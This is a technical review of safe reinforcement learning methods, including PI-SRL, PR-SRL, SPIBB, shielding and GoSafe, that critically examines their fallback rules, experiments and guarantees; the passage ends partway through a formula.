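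They attribute this to the bad start but don't explain how it has that effect. The filter that protects a good policy may be part of the reason, because it compares each episode only with the best so far. If nearly every episode ends in a crash, the best so far may itself be a crash, and the agent then learns from similar episodes, which would help to preserve a bad policy.

Average reward may also be a poor measure of safety. The poor case base averaged only 8% less reward than the safe copy, but it crashed and the safe copy didn't.

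In 2019, García and Fernández ran a harsher test, using a poor and a very poor policy as the *baseline*, so that the controller called in unknown states could itself crash. The results were similar. PI-SRL still learned a near-optimal policy with the poor baseline but did far worse with the very poor one. It can therefore improve on a baseline that sometimes crashes, but it will crash while it learns, which the baseline was meant to prevent.

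### How close the known region lies to danger

To explain the number of failures, García and Fernández point to the distance between the known region and the error states. They tracked the known region during learning. In pole-balancing, it began near the limits, where a slightly different push was enough to tip the pole too far. Because the reward is highest with the pole upright and the cart in the centre, the agent's cases gradually gathered there. In the high-noise runs, 126 failures came in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the remaining 8,000, so the failure rate fell by more than half even though the exploration noise was just as high.

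The helicopter's known region was close to the hovering point from the start, far from every crash limit, and crashes were rare throughout. The poor and very poor case bases were near the limits, and the agent using them crashed most at the beginning and less as its cases moved inwards.

In the parking task, by contrast, improving the policy meant driving closer to the obstacle. At first, the case base held only the long route around the obstacle's upper side. By trial 50, the agent had found a shorter path on the same side, closer to the obstacle, and by trial 100 it had also found an even shorter one around the lower side. By trial 200, the old route was no longer in memory, because the agent deletes the cases it uses least. The best-scoring agent crashed in a sixth of its parking trials, while the best-scoring setting in pole-balancing led to failures in at most about 2% of trials.

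This makes hovering and pole-balancing fairly easy tests of a safe learning method, since the reward in both already steers the agent away from danger. Many real tasks are more like parking. A faster route often passes closer to obstacles, and a more profitable company may carry more debt. SIMBA might have shown how PI-SRL handles this trade-off, but García and Fernández found its states too complicated to draw, so they give no picture of how the known region moved.

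The link between distance and failures is plausible, but the paper didn't test it separately. The four tasks differ in many ways besides distance, and the case bases closest to the crash limits were also worse policies. The paper suggests that a later version could raise σ when the known region is far from the error states and lower it when the two are close. An agent would need to know roughly where the error states are to do this, and PI-SRL has no such information.

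### Later tests

The clearest later check on these results is a 2019 paper by the same two researchers, García and Fernández. They ran PI-SRL again on the helicopter and SIMBA tasks to compare it with a successor, PR-SRL, which may consult the baseline before the agent leaves the known region. PI-SRL again learned good policies but had some failures. In the helicopter task, the number of steps that the baseline flew stayed almost constant over the first 50 episodes of step two, evidently because exploration noise kept carrying the helicopter into new unknown states even as earlier ones became known.

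Another experiment tested whether PI-SRL needs its first step. When the agent started step two with an empty case base, it did worse at first because the baseline was doing nearly all the flying. It then caught up, with about as many crashes as the normal version. Step one is therefore useful mainly to someone who wants a copy of the baseline for its own sake.

No published work appears to have tested PI-SRL on a physical machine, but its successor, PR-SRL, has had such a test. In *Teaching a humanoid robot to walk faster through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Shafie (2020) used PR-SRL on a real NAO, a small humanoid robot. The baseline was a set of walking parameters, such as step size and speed, that already kept the robot upright. The robot learned to walk faster than it had with those settings, and it learned more quickly and fell less often than with the other algorithms they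 tried.

Other researchers have since applied the general idea to physical robots without a case base. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* describes a four-legged robot that learned with two policies and fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes of practice. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents SOOPER, which falls back on a cautious policy when its model of the robot predicts trouble. Unlike PI-SRL, SOOPER comes with a proof of safety throughout learning.

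## PR-SRL: consulting the baseline before the edge is reached

PI-SRL never calls the baseline in a known state, even when the helicopter has drifted close to the threshold. García and Fernández (2019) describe how the helicopter can already be about to crash when it enters an unknown state, and by then the baseline's advice can only postpone the impact. They add that on a real aircraft, the first such crash would probably end the learning too.

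PR-SRL (Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning) addresses this by making the fallback probabilistic. The further a state is from the nearest stored case, the more likely the baseline is to choose the next action, and this probability starts to rise well before the distance reaches θ. PR-SRL also drops the separate step of copying the baseline, so the agent starts with an empty memory.

### Borrowing from policy reuse

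The random choice comes from *π-reuse*, a technique for learning a new task with the help of a policy from an earlier one. At each step, the agent follows the old policy with probability ψ. Otherwise it follows the new policy, with an occasional random action. This probability shrinks over the episode. If ψ starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.95 at each step, it is about 0.36 after 20 steps.

In PR-SRL, the baseline takes the place of the old policy, and the case base takes the place of the new one. The probability ψ no longer follows a timetable. It equals the risk function, so it depends on where the helicopter is and not on how long it has been flying. At every step the agent does the following:

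1. It finds the nearest case and computes the risk ϱ from the distance.
2. With probability ϱ, the baseline chooses the action, and the agent notes the state and action as a possible new case.
3. Otherwise, the agent performs the nearest case's action with exploration noise added, and notes the altered action as a possible replacement for the stored one.

When the episode ends, the agent filters it and updates the memory as in PI-SRL's second step. Since the memory changes only between episodes, the baseline controls the entire first episode. García and Fernández expect this to make the early episodes safer. They also suggest that a memory built to imitate the baseline might bias what the agent learns later.

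### The shape of the risk function

The new risk function is a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that turns any number x into a probability:

ϱ = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

At x = 0 the probability is 0.5. It approaches 0 as x becomes very negative and 1 as x becomes very large. With d for the distance to the nearest case, the simplest version uses

x = k(d − θ)/θ

The parameter k sets how steep the curve is, and at high values the curve looks much like PI-SRL's step from 0 to 1. But this version gives the baseline only an even chance of acting at the threshold, and just beyond it the agent would still often experiment in unknown states. García and Fernández therefore shift the curve to the left by θ/k, which means replacing d with d + θ/k:

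x = (k/θ)(d + θ/k − θ) = k(d − θ)/θ + 1

The shift adds 1 to x at every distance, which multiplies the odds of a fallback by e (about 2.7). At the threshold, this raises the probability of a fallback from 0.5 to 0.73, whatever the value of k.

The formula in the authors' own version of the paper has −θ/k where the one here has +θ/k. A minus sign would move the curve to the right, contrary to the paper's description, and lower the probability at the threshold to 0.27. The experimental counts also fit only the plus sign.

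With θ = 0.3, as in the helicopter task, the probability of following the baseline is:

| Distance to nearest case | PI-SRL | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 0.00002 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.30 (the threshold) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
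| 0.60 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.999 | almost 1 |

The top row shows why a small k makes the method so cautious. At k = 1, the baseline acts half the time even in a state identical to a stored one, so it flies at least 3,000 steps of an average 6,000-step episode, however much the agent has learned. At k = 3 the minimum is about 715 steps, and at k = 6 it is about 40.

Beyond the threshold, a smaller k makes the agent less cautious. At twice the threshold distance, an agent with k = 1 experiments 12% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% at k = 6. García and Fernández write that lower values of k make the agent less likely to treat unknown states as known, but their formula implies the opposite for any given state past the threshold. A small k presumably keeps the helicopter safe because the baseline takes control so often near the stored cases that the agent seldom strays far from them.

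At every step, the agent chooses at random whether to use the baseline, which helps when the helicopter is drifting away from known states. Suppose k = 6 and the helicopter drifts through distances of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The baseline's chances of acting are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, so there is a 90% chance that it acts at least once. Choosing again at every step helps less when the helicopter needs to return. Under PI-SRL, the baseline keeps control until the helicopter reaches a known state. Under PR-SRL, a helicopter that stays at the threshold gets on average fewer than four baseline actions in a row before the agent experiments again. If a recovery needed ten in a row at that distance, it would get them about 4% of the time.

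### Needless calls and missed calls

Relative to the threshold, this random choice produces two kinds of misclassification. In a *needless call*, the baseline acts in a known state, which reduces performance somewhat. In a *missed call*, the agent experiments in an unknown state, which may crash the helicopter. PI-SRL makes neither mistake because it applies the threshold exactly.

García and Fernández counted needless and missed calls to the baseline in the helicopter task. With k = 12 and no shift, an average episode passed through 5,283 known states and 717 unknown ones. The agent made 483 needless calls and missed 122, about one in six of the calls the threshold required. Shifting the curve cut missed calls to 47 but raised needless ones to 739.

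Even without the shift, the baseline flew about 1,078 steps per episode, compared with 667 under PI-SRL. The unshifted curve is symmetrical about the threshold, but the helicopter spends far more time inside the threshold than outside it, so replacing PI-SRL's step function with the curve adds more baseline actions than it removes.

Both mistakes also affect the memory. After a good episode, the agent stores a new case wherever the baseline acted, including in states it already knew. A needless call can therefore place one of the baseline's mediocre actions right beside a better one, and the agent will then use the mediocre action in every state closest to it. At k = 1 this can happen on half the steps or more, which may be another reason why small values of k limit performance. After a missed call in a good episode, the agent may replace the action in the nearest stored case with one it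 tried more than θ away, which changes how it acts around the stored case.

### Hovering without crashes

For the main helicopter test, García and Fernández fixed the exploration noise at σ = 0.009, the level at which PI-SRL had earned its highest reward but also crashed. They ran PR-SRL ten times at each of four values of k, for 5,000 episodes per run. The helicopter never crashed at k = 1, 3 or 6, but it did crash at k = 12. Small values of k lowered final performance, but at k = 6 the agent earned about as much reward as PI-SRL and the evolutionary method that won the 2009 competition each did.

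This is a substantial improvement, because PI-SRL's best crash-free setting in 2012 had lost more than twice as much reward per episode.

The unshifted curve gave slightly more reward at each k but also caused crashes. At k = 6, however, the agent using it crashed less than the PI-SRL agent and earned a similar reward, even though it sometimes experimented in unknown states and the PI-SRL agent never did. Calling the baseline early evidently prevented more harm than experimenting beyond θ caused, which supports García and Fernández's complaint that PI-SRL's fallback comes too late.

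It is less clear that the *gradual* rise in probability reduces crashes. PR-SRL's baseline flew more steps in total, and that alone might reduce them. One way to check would be to move PI-SRL's cut-off in from 0.3 to 0.25, the distance at which the shifted curve with k = 6 reaches one half. If that version also stopped crashing, an earlier cut-off would be enough. García and Fernández tested only the original step function and the two kinds of curve.

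### The same settings in the business game

The results followed the same pattern in SIMBA, the company simulator, over ten runs of 100 episodes. The company never went bankrupt at k = 1, 3 or 6, but sometimes did at k = 12. At k = 6 it performed about as well as under PI-SRL, which did cause bankruptcies. Smaller values of k were too conservative. The noise level was σ = 90. The paper gives it as 0.9 in another passage, but PI-SRL had caused no bankruptcies at that level in 2012.

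One value of k thus worked well in two very different tasks, even though σ was 10,000 times larger in SIMBA than in the helicopter task. This is partly because the formula uses only the ratio of d to θ, so k doesn't depend on the units in which states are measured. García and Fernández call k = 6 a good intermediate value. Two tasks are limited evidence for a default, though, because a state halfway to the threshold may be harmless in one task and nearly fatal in another.

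### When the baseline itself crashes

The runs without crashes all used a baseline that didn't crash either. García and Fernández also tested PR-SRL at k = 6 with the two bad baselines they had tried with PI-SRL: a poor controller that crashed occasionally and a very poor one that crashed constantly. As before, the agent learned a near-optimal policy with the poor controller but did far worse with the very poor one.

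In both cases, PR-SRL crashed far less than PI-SRL did with the same baseline, and less than the baseline did when flying alone. It still crashed, mostly early on, but the crashes became rarer as the stored cases moved away from the crash limits.

An agent can become safer than its baseline policy because it discards bad episodes and so keeps mainly the actions from the baseline's better flights. Calling the baseline may then be more dangerous than letting the agent act. A smaller k is normally the cautious setting, but in this case it would call the worse policy more often. García and Fernández report runs with a bad baseline only for k = 6, so the effect of k in such runs remains unknown.

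### How strong the evidence for "completely" is

García and Fernández conclude that PR-SRL can "completely avoid" failures during learning. For the helicopter at k = 6, the evidence is 50,000 simulated episodes without a crash. If these were independent trials, the crash rate would be below about 1 in 17,000 episodes, with 95% confidence. But the episodes in a run share a memory, and a run whose memory had spread towards a crash limit could produce many crashes. It is safer to count whole runs, and ten runs without a crash are compatible with crashes in up to a quarter of all runs. For SIMBA, the per-episode calculation gives a bankruptcy rate of up to 1 in 330.

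The choice of tasks also matters because the reward for hovering already steers the agent away from danger, and García and Fernández did not test PR-SRL on the parking task, where better routes ran closer to the obstacle.

PR-SRL would still have trouble there because it measures only the distance to stored cases. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the agent had stored a state at 1.6 metres, θ was 0.4, and a wall stood at 1.9 metres. At 1.8 metres, 10 centimetres from the wall, PR-SRL with k = 6 would call the baseline 12% of the time. That is better than PI-SRL, which would never call it there, but the agent would still experiment the other 88% of the time.

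On a physical robot, the NAO, García and Shafie reported a reduction in falls.

### Finding k and σ

The crash-free results also exclude the search for good settings. García and Fernández advise starting with σ at 9 × 10⁻⁷ and k at 1, then raising k from run to run, up to about 12. If the policy is still not good enough, the user multiplies σ by ten, resets k to 1 and starts again. Resetting k to its most cautious value each time σ increases makes risk rise more smoothly than when σ is the only control.

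If the user tries the four values of k from the experiments each time, the successful combination is the nineteenth setting tried for the helicopter and the thirty-fifth for SIMBA. García and Fernández skipped most of this search by taking σ from their earlier PI-SRL experiments, some of which had ended in crashes and bankruptcies.

The search also needs a stopping point. García and Fernández point out that a user satisfied with the results at k = 6 need not try k = 12, and so avoids its crashes. But that user has to recognise a good policy without knowing how much better the next setting might be. A user hoping for a little more reward will move on to k = 12, where a crash may be the first sign of having gone too far. García and Fernández acknowledge that their guidelines can't guarantee exploration without failures.

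### Asking whether the baseline can still cope

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, deals with late fallback more directly. Each episode has a budget for cost, which measures harm or violations of a safety limit. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of future cost if it takes that action and the baseline controls every step after it. If the total would reach the budget, the baseline takes over at once.

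Suppose the budget is 1 and the agent has used 0.3. The agent may take a proposed action if the forecast after it is 0.5, but not if the forecast is 0.8, even if it has visited the present state many times. PR-SRL's risk function, by contrast, depends only on the state, so it gives the same probability of fallback whether the noise is about to produce a tiny or a large change in the rotor setting.

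The forecast comes from a learned model of how the system responds to actions. SOOPER adds a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain, which counts against actions that lead to unfamiliar states. The method provably stays within its budget with high probability if there are known limits on how sharply the system's behaviour can change, the model's error estimates are reliable, and the baseline is itself within budget from the starting states. The budget applies to the *expected* cost, so an individual run may still exceed it.

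SOOPER also trains the agent to avoid needing the baseline. The agent practises in simulations based on its learned model, and a simulated episode ends as soon as an action would trigger the fallback. The agent then receives a low estimate of what the baseline would have earned from there, so it learns to prefer routes on which it can safely do better without help. PR-SRL doesn't discourage calls to the baseline in this way, and after a good episode the agent adds the baseline's actions to its memory.

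## SPIBB: keeping the baseline where the data are thin

PI-SRL, PR-SRL and SOOPER learn by experimenting, which some organisations can't allow. A hospital won't let software try out treatments on patients, and a company that installs a controller in thousands of devices may be unable to correct a bad one quickly. But they often have a log of how an existing policy behaved. Learning a new policy from such a log, with no further contact with the environment, is called *offline* or *batch* reinforcement learning.

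The baseline is the policy that produced the log. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) looked for a new policy that would very probably do at least as well. Their method, SPIBB, which reached its final form in 2019, copies the baseline except where the log holds enough evidence to justify a change.

### A minimum count for every action

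The simplest way to use a log is to build a model from it. For each action in each state, the learner records how often each next state followed and the average reward, then computes the best policy for that model. Some actions appear in the log only once or twice, and a few of those will have turned out well by luck. A learner that picks the highest estimate tends to pick these actions. Exploration would soon reveal the mistake, but an offline learner's mistake is revealed only when its policy is used.

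SPIBB guards against this with a minimum count, m:

1. It counts how often the log contains each action in each state.
2. If an action's count is below m, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the baseline does.
3. All the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that reach m.

The estimated values depend on what the agent does later, so the algorithm recalculates them for the new policy and repeats the third step until nothing changes.

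Suppose a telephone booking system has three possible replies to an unclear request, and m is 10:

| Reply | Baseline probability | Times in log | Estimated value | Greedy learner | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 0.5 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer a list | 0.3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Transfer the call | 0.2 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 0.7 |

(These numbers keep the arithmetic simple. In a real log of 68 such requests, a reply with probability 0.3 would appear about 20 times.)

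The greedy policy always offers a list, a reply that appears only three times in the log. SPIBB keeps the probability of that reply at 0.3 and moves the other 0.7 to the better of the two well-tested replies. If the true value of offering a list is −5, the greedy policy earns −5, the baseline −0.6 and SPIBB −0.1. If the true value is 5, the baseline earns 2.4 and SPIBB 2.9. SPIBB beats the baseline by 0.5 in both cases because both policies offer the list equally often, so its advantage depends only on the estimates for the two well-tested replies.

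PI-SRL classifies a whole state as known after a single visit. SPIBB classifies each action in a state separately, so the agent can follow the baseline on one action and its own estimates on the others.

### Two ways to loosen the rule

Laroche and colleagues also tested a relaxed variant, in which the new policy may take a rare action *less* often than the baseline does, but never more often. With the estimates in the table, it gives the same result as strict SPIBB. If the estimate for offering a list falls from 5 to 0.5, strict SPIBB still offers the list 30% of the time, while the relaxed variant transfers every call.

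That is a good decision if the list is a poor reply. But if its true value is 5 and the three logged calls just happened to be bad, the relaxed policy earns 2, less than the baseline's 2.4. The relaxed variant therefore has no guarantee. It still did better than the strict version in most experiments, probably because a reasonable baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so the actions it rarely takes are often worth dropping.

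In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) questioned the sharp cut-off. With a threshold of ten, an action seen nine times keeps its baseline probability, while one seen ten times may receive all the available probability. Their version gives each state a budget for changes to the policy. Shifting probability to or from an action uses up the budget in proportion to the uncertainty of the action's estimate, which is inversely proportional to the square root of its count.

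In the booking example, the uncertainties are then proportional to 0.16, 0.58 and 0.20. With a budget of 0.1 in these units, the best change moves 0.14 of probability from asking again to offering a list, giving probabilities of about 0.36, 0.44 and 0.20. The soft version thus raises the probability of the reply seen three times, which both earlier versions forbid. In tests it beat SPIBB on average and in its worst runs. Its theoretical support is weaker, because the safety bounds apply only if the published algorithms are restricted further.

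### What the guarantee promises

For strict SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

value of new policy ≥ value of baseline − ζ

Both values are those of the starting state, and δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky log. The allowed loss is

ζ = [4V_max / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/m) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)] − G

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible size of a return, and G is the improvement over the baseline that the estimated model predicts. (The main text of the paper prints the logarithm outside the square root, but the proof has it inside.)

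Raising m fourfold halves the first term, but it also fixes more actions at their baseline probabilities, so G shrinks. With a short log, the new policy may be little more than a copy of the baseline. Lowering m gives the learner more freedom but weakens the guarantee.

The theorem's guarantee is extremely weak for any realistic log. In a maze of 25 squares with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns that never exceed 1, setting m = 10 and δ = 0.05 makes the first term of the bound about 181. This is far more than any policy could lose. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of every action that SPIBB is free to change. Users therefore set m by hand, usually between 5 and a few hundred.

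The factor 2^S makes the necessary count grow in proportion to the number of states, because it allows for an action that could lead to any state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) later tightened the formula by breaking each transition into a chain of two-way choices, so the count grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In the 25-square maze, the necessary count would still be about 18 million observations.

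Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pooled counts from states that share a transition probability, which cut the data needed by about two orders of magnitude in some tasks. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square, so observations from one square are evidence about the others. However, one wrong estimate then affects many states, and the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. These losses were all within the allowed ζ, but ζ was about 2,895 in a simulated taxi task. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, ζ was 41 with a minimum count of 200 and 19 with a minimum of 1,000.

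Some descriptions of the method overstate the guarantee. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) uses the count rule to train game-playing agents and says the fallback ensures that performance cannot drop below the baseline. The theorem allows a loss of up to ζ, and a larger loss with probability up to δ. It also assumes that the baseline collected the log.

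### The maze experiments

Because the formula guarantees so little, the evidence for SPIBB is mainly experimental. Laroche and colleagues began with a five-by-five maze in which the agent starts in one corner and earns 1 point for reaching the opposite corner. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, backwards 5% and to each side 10%. With discounting, the baseline's value was 0.4, equivalent to arriving in about 18 steps, and the best possible value was 0.6, equivalent to about 10 steps.

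They generated logs of 10 to 10,000 episodes, trained a policy on each log with every method, and repeated this 100,000 times. They reported the average result over all runs and the average over the worst 1%, which matters more to someone who has only one log and will use only one policy.

The greedy learner beat the baseline on average, but it quite often produced a disastrous policy, sometimes from very large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a long log contained them only once or twice. The relaxed SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs. The strict version did too, except for slight losses when m was low and the log held only ten episodes.

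Two of the rival methods were *pessimistic*, meaning that they gave lower values to whatever the log left uncertain. One planned for the worst model compatible with the log, and its policies stayed in the middle of the maze, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. The other subtracted a penalty for rarely seen actions and worked well only when the penalty was set within a narrow range. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) makes the related criticism that pessimism can penalise a well-tested action merely because it leads to states that rarely appear in the log. SPIBB avoids this problem because it responds to uncertainty by copying the baseline, which did reach the goal.

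When a random policy collected the log instead, SPIBB still outperformed the competing algorithms, but it was no longer fully safe when m was 10 or less and there were at most 20 episodes. The strict version now did slightly better than the relaxed one, since the random policy did not favour good actions.

The benefit also depends on the baseline, and the fallback is most useful when the baseline is already good. Laroche and colleagues tested baselines ranging from nearly random to nearly optimal in randomly generated tasks with 50 states. With a nearly random baseline, the greedy learner did better than SPIBB on small logs, even in its worst runs, because almost any change was an improvement. With a nearly optimal baseline, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs.

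### Counting when no state occurs twice

In a continuous world, nearly every count would be 0 or 1. For such tasks, Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. To judge an action in a state s, the algorithm finds every occasion in the log when the baseline took that action, and adds up

max(0, 1 − d(s, sᵢ))

where d is the Euclidean distance to the logged state sᵢ. Three records at distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.3 contribute 0.9, 0.6 and 0, a pseudo-count of 1.5.

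This reintroduces case retrieval, with the log as the case base. A neural network estimates the value of each action, and the agent uses the stored cases only to check whether it may act on that estimate, not to copy the nearest case's action. If m is 5, ten records at a distance of 0.5 are enough for the agent to act on the estimate, but one perfect match isn't.

The test used a simplified helicopter that moves in a flat, square box. Its state is its position and velocity along two axes, and its nine actions push it forwards, backwards or not at all along each axis. It starts near one corner and should leave the box as close as possible to the opposite one, where it can earn up to 10 points. It gets −1 for leaving far from that corner or exceeding the speed limit. The baseline was a partly trained network with some randomness in its choices. Laroche and colleagues made 20 logs of each size,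 from 10,000 to 30,000 steps, and trained 15 policies on each log.

Without the fallback, the network averaged about −0.5 points on the smallest logs, well below the baseline, and its worst tenth of runs averaged −1, the lowest possible score. With the fallback, the network's average beat the baseline's for every m from 1 upwards, and its worst tenth of runs beat the baseline's worst tenth once m reached 8. Nadjahi and colleagues later found that, at their best settings, both SPIBB and the soft version did better in their worst tenth of runs than the baseline did on average.

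These gains are large, but no theorem guarantees them. The proof assumes a finite number of states and true counts, in which every observation is a sample of the same transition. A record from a nearby state is a sample of a slightly different transition, and the network adds its own errors. Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are also lost once a network estimates the values.

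The pseudo-count in this test also gives distant records a lot of weight. The box is only one unit wide, so a record from half a box away, at the same velocity, still counts as half an observation. With thousands of records, common actions probably reach the minimum count almost everywhere, so the rule mainly restricts actions that the baseline seldom takes. The researchers found that an m of 8 was enough by flying the trained policies in the simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how to choose m offline.

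In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) recover some of the theory for neural networks, but for an agent that learns online. Each update may change the probability of an action only by a limited factor, for example by no more than a fifth. They prove limits on how much an update can harm performance, which depend on how accurately the agent's learned model predicts what happens next. On 57 Atari games, the method matched or beat PPO, a standard learning algorithm. However, it limits change only relative to the most recent policy, so after many updates the agent may be far from any policy that a person once judged safe.

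### A safe improvement can crash more often

PI-SRL's experiments counted crashes, whereas SPIBB's guarantee covers only the expected return. Suppose a crash scores −1 point, and a baseline crashes in 1% of flights and earns 5 points in each of the others. A new policy crashes in 5% of flights and earns 8 points in each of the others. Its average return is 7.55, compared with 4.94 for the baseline, so it counts as a safe improvement even though it crashes five times as often. SPIBB also copies the baseline's actions in rarely visited states, even if those actions are dangerous.

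Other researchers use "safe" in offline learning in a sense closer to the everyday one. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) seek the highest return from a fixed dataset subject to explicit safety constraints. *SNPL* (2025) describes a method that tests whole policies against separate "guardrail" measures and returns the baseline unchanged if no policy passes.

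Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two meanings. They point out that SPIBB only assumes its baseline is safe, and add a *shield*, a filter that removes dangerous actions. The user must list the unsafe states and the target states, and must know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The method uses the log to work out a range for each transition's probability. It then calculates each action's worst-case probability, within those ranges, of leading to an unsafe state before the agent reaches a target, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards. The shield removes any action for which this probability exceeds a set limit.

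It also removes those actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the remaining actions, so the fallback no longer repeats the baseline's known mistakes. This differs substantially from PI-SRL, PR-SRL and ordinary SPIBB, in which the agent must use the baseline unchanged.

Galesloot and colleagues ran each of four tasks 1,000 times. In the largest, a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it, whatever the size of the log. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

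The shield assesses the risk of each action from the current state onwards and doesn't count risks already taken, so a limit of 20% per action doesn't cap the risk of a whole episode at 20%. In some states of the random tasks, every action was risky, and the method could only choose among the least risky ones.

### Counting similar patients

*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) adapts SPIBB to records of 78 children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Both the states and the baseline have to be estimated from this small log, which covers about 6,000 hours. Each hour, the software recommends raising, lowering or leaving unchanged each of four settings, such as the blood flow.

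No two hours are identical, so the researchers grouped similar ones into clusters and counted how often clinicians had made each change within a cluster. They tried minimum counts of 5, 10 and 15. If a change's count is below the minimum, the policy keeps the clinicians' own frequency for that change in that cluster.

The method's choices differed from clinicians' choices 71% less often than an unrestricted learner's did. Its estimated value was also higher than that of a policy that only imitated clinicians. It did 38% better than the unrestricted learner on a score that combines estimated value with closeness to clinicians, though such a score favors a method that copies clinicians by design. The software was not used to treat any children, and the values are estimates from the same kind of records that trained it.

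The fallback is also weaker here than in the maze, where Laroche and colleagues knew the baseline's exact probabilities in every state. The ECMO software has only an estimate of what clinicians do, and that estimate is poorest in the clusters with the fewest records, where the policy relies on it most. If a cluster contains four hours of data, the estimate there reflects only what the staff did in those four hours.

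## GoSafe: a robot that stores safe states with a backup for each

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) gives a robot many baselines. The robot's memory pairs each safe state with a *backup*, a way of controlling the robot that should keep it safe from there. PI-SRL, PR-SRL and SPIBB each use a single baseline, and none checks whether that baseline can still avoid an accident from the state where it takes over. GoSafe decides when to switch to a backup based on how quickly safety can deteriorate, whereas PI-SRL uses a heuristic, θ.

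The robot's policy is a controller with a fixed form and a few adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a controller that balances a pole, for example, one parameter sets how hard the motor reacts when the pole tilts. Learning means finding a good *setting* of these parameters in few experiments, since each experiment takes time and adds wear to the hardware.

### SafeOpt tries only what it predicts to be safe

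GoSafe extends SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015. Each SafeOpt experiment runs the robot from the same starting state with one setting and produces two noisy measurements, a reward and a constraint value. The constraint value could be, for example, the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle during the run. A negative constraint value means a failure.

A statistical model called a *Gaussian process* then predicts both figures for settings that the robot hasn't tried. For each setting it gives a best guess m and an uncertainty s, which is small near tried settings and grows further away. A function called the *kernel* determines how much a result at one setting reveals about another, so it acts as the similarity measure. From the constraint's m and s, SafeOpt computes a cautious estimate

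l = m − βs

where β is large enough that the true value very probably lies above l.

SafeOpt also needs a *Lipschitz constant*, Lₐ, the most that the constraint value can change per unit of change in the setting. With it, SafeOpt certifies untried settings near a safe one, as Murali and colleagues do with L for states near a visited one. SafeOpt looks among these settings for what *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) calls potential maximisers, which might beat the best setting so far, and potential expanders, which might enlarge the safe set. It tries whichever of these candidates has the most uncertain result.

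The safe set grows outwards in small steps, so it can't cross a gap. Suppose a parameter is safe between 0.1 and 0.3 and between 0.6 and 0.9, but the pole falls at any value in between. Starting from 0.2, SafeOpt will never try 0.7, even if that is the best setting. According to the proofs in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), exploration would stop at the same border even with perfect knowledge of the constraint.

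### Interrupting an experiment

In SafeOpt, an experiment is indivisible: the algorithm picks a setting and gets a result. But a pole takes time to fall, and the robot's sensors can follow it as it does. Baumann and colleagues use that time to intervene. GoSafe has three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state until there is nothing more to gain.
2. It starts the robot from other states as well, using only combinations of state and setting that it predicts to be safe. Each combination it certifies goes into memory as a state with its backup.
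3. It tries a setting from anywhere in the range and watches the robot's state. If the state reaches the border of the region that has backups, the robot switches to the backup stored there for the rest of the run.

If a stage 3 run ends without an interruption, the robot had a backup at every point, so the new setting was safe. GoSafe adds the setting to the safe set and returns to stage 1 from there. In the example, it can reach 0.7 without trying 0.5.

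If the backup took over, GoSafe records the setting and the state where this happened, and doesn't try that setting again unless the safe region later grows past that state. PI-SRL keeps no such record. The setting may still be safe, since the run might have ended well without the backup. Stage 2 has to come before stage 3 because, with few backups in memory, almost every run with a distant setting would soon reach the border of the safe region.

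### The switching condition

GoSafe divides the state space into a grid and switches to a backup at the last grid point that has one. This assumes continuous monitoring, but real sensors take readings at intervals. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend switching slightly before the border of the stored safe states, by a margin that suits the robot's speed and sampling rate.

Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *GoSafeOpt*, an extension of GoSafe, turned this margin into a formula. At each check, the experiment may continue only if the memory contains a state xₛ, with a backup setting aₛ, for which

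l(aₛ) ≥ Lₓ × (‖x − xₛ‖ + Ξ)

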